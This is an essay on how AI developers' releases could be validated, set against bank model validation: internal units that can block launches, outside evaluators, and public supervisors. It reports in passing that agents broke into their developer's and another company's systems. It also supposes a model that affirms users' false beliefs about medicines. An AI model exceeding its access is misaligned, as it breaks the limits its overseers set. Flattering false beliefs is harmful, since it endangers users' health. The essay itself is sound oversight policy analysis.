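Suppose validators at a bank find a fault that would cause $100 million in losses. Fixing it would delay the launch by four weeks and cost $40 million in lost business. Managers who care only about profit should delay the launch, because fixing the fault would save the bank a net $60 million.

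Suppose a developer faces the same choice. Its new model supports users' false beliefs about medicines, which would lead some of them to stop taking drugs they need. As before, the harm would total $100 million and a four-week delay would cost $40 million. But few of the users could prove what caused their illness, so the developer expects to lose only $5 million in legal claims and canceled subscriptions. Managers who care only about profit would release the model. They would wait only if the developer had to bear at least 40 percent of the harm.

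The validators at both companies are equally skilled and have found equally serious faults. The bank's validators can tell managers that they are saving the company money, while the developer's have to ask managers to give up $35 million to protect other people. Many managers would do so, and a scandal might cost the developer much more than it expects, but a system of review should not depend on managers' goodwill or the risk of scandal.

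A developer also gets less feedback on its mistakes than a bank does. A bank sees a bad loan in its own accounts when the payments stop. A user who becomes ill after taking an assistant's advice may never tell the developer, and both the user and the doctor may fail to connect the illness with the conversation. The developer's validators therefore have to look for such harm themselves.

Banks also pass some losses on to others, including the deposit insurance fund, and a bank's customers bear part of the harm when its fee assistant misleads them. Developers, in turn, bear some losses directly. In the incident that OpenAI's auditors uncovered in July, the company's agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as those of another company, Hugging Face. A bank that builds a product on a developer's model also has good reasons to test that product, but its validators can protect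 only the bank's own customers and cannot make the developer fix the underlying model.

Three kinds of change could strengthen the position of the developer's validators. Legislators could make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, which would bring their incentives closer to a bank's. The developer could give its validators power that does not depend on persuading managers. Or someone outside the company could hold that power.

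### An internal unit that can block a release

Suppose a developer specifies that its model should not support false beliefs and allows a failure rate of 1 percent. A week before launch, validators find a rate of 6 percent in long conversations about medicines.

An AI developer with an internal validation unit could not release a model without the signature of the head of validation. If she refused, the launch would stop unless a board committee overruled her in writing. Her staff would already know the model and have access to all the data, so they could test a corrected version within days.

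Capture is the obvious danger, and Schuett listed it among the limits of internal audit. If the chief executive controls the validation unit's budget, the head of validation might agree to measure only short conversations, where the failure rate is 0.8 percent, and then sign a record stating that the model passed.

The board can make this less likely by setting her pay and requiring its own approval before anyone dismisses her. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend recording each important decision before the company acts on it, along with the objections and the name of the person who decided. They also recommend that developers publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of releases stopped. These measures would help outsiders notice a weak unit, but they would not help much if the directors themselves wanted to launch regardless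 of the risks.

### An outside validator with continuous access

An outside organization could test the same model and find the same 6 percent. Under the terms Anthropic has given METR, the organization could tell the company and publish its finding, but the developer could still launch the model. Publication might discourage the launch, because the developer would have to explain to customers why it had released a model that failed its own standard.

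Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have developers give validators, by contract, the power to stop certain actions. They suggest covering very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and agents operating outside a test environment. To protect users from the false advice about medicines, the contract would also have to cover the release of a model that fails a published conduct threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues would finance the validators from a fund that all participating developers pay into, so that no developer pays its own validator.

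Developers worry most about confidentiality. To find out why a model fails, validators may need to see how the developer trained it, information that would be valuable to competitors. If the developer withholds it, validators can measure the failure rate but may not be able to judge the cause or the proposed fix.

Other industries have partial solutions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under strict agreements. The board could receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. According to Clubic, Anthropic already separates METR's embedded team from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. Much conduct testing also needs no trade secrets. For example, validators can measure how often a model gives false advice about medicines by reviewing conversations after the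 developer removes users' names.

The validators would also need supervision, because developers could otherwise shop around for a lenient one. That is easier when developers choose their own reviewers, as Reuters notes Anthropic and OpenAI do. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit similar to the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the authority to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait for a period before moving to or from a job at a developer.

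### A public supervisor that examines the internal unit

A public supervisor could leave most testing to the developer's validators and check how well they do it, as bank examiners do. In the example, the supervisor would ask why the validators had planned to test only short conversations. It could then order longer tests and, if the law allowed, delay the release until it had the results.

Amodei has supported something similar for severe risks. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. However, Calvin criticizes a draft bill from Anthropic that he believes would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

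A government agency may struggle to hire people who understand the technology, since AI developers can pay them much more. Without enough staff, even compulsory review can become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about a proposal to have CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. If CAISI could complete 10 evaluations in a year when developers released 25 models, 15 models would be released without a completed evaluation.

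A supervisor needs fewer people to examine validators' work than to repeat it. Only three to six US companies are at the forefront of AI, according to the LessWrong essay. If the supervisor assigned 15 to 20 staff to each, as at the largest banks, it would need 45 to 120 people. At $400,000 a year per person, including overheads, that would cost $18 million to $48 million a year. Developers could cover this through fees, which fund many financial supervisors.

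The supervisor would still have to run some tests itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator let the manufacturer check largely on its own. Two crashes killed 346 people. A supervisor that read only the validators' reports could miss a fault in the same way, so it might rerun 5 percent of their tests and have its own experts grade a sample of conversations.

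Public supervisors can be captured as well. Some hope to work for the companies they oversee, and others come to share those companies' outlook after years of daily contact. Supervisors may also hesitate to use their powers. The Swiss supervisor FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

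Supervising a model's conduct creates an additional danger, because a behavior specification covers how the model discusses politics and religion, and officials with discretion over releases could press a developer to change those answers. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily, and his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, notes that their accountability is sometimes limited. Legislators could reduce the danger by letting the supervisor examine whether the developer tests its model properly against its own specification, but not the specification's provisions on lawful speech. The line would sometimes be hard to draw, because an official could demand endless tests of a provision he disliked.

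A public supervisor is the best candidate for supervising the validators because it is the only one of these reviewers that a developer can't choose or dismiss. It would rely on a unit inside the developer to test every release, and that unit needs the power to block a launch if its findings are to matter before users are harmed. Outside validators could give a second opinion on difficult provisions and partly fill in for the supervisor until one exists.

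Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumors spread about them, though no law required it to. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Legislators later gave much of this work to public supervisors. AI developers could make a similar agreement now, without waiting for a law. But a developer that disliked the results could leave, and antitrust law might limit what competitors can agree on.
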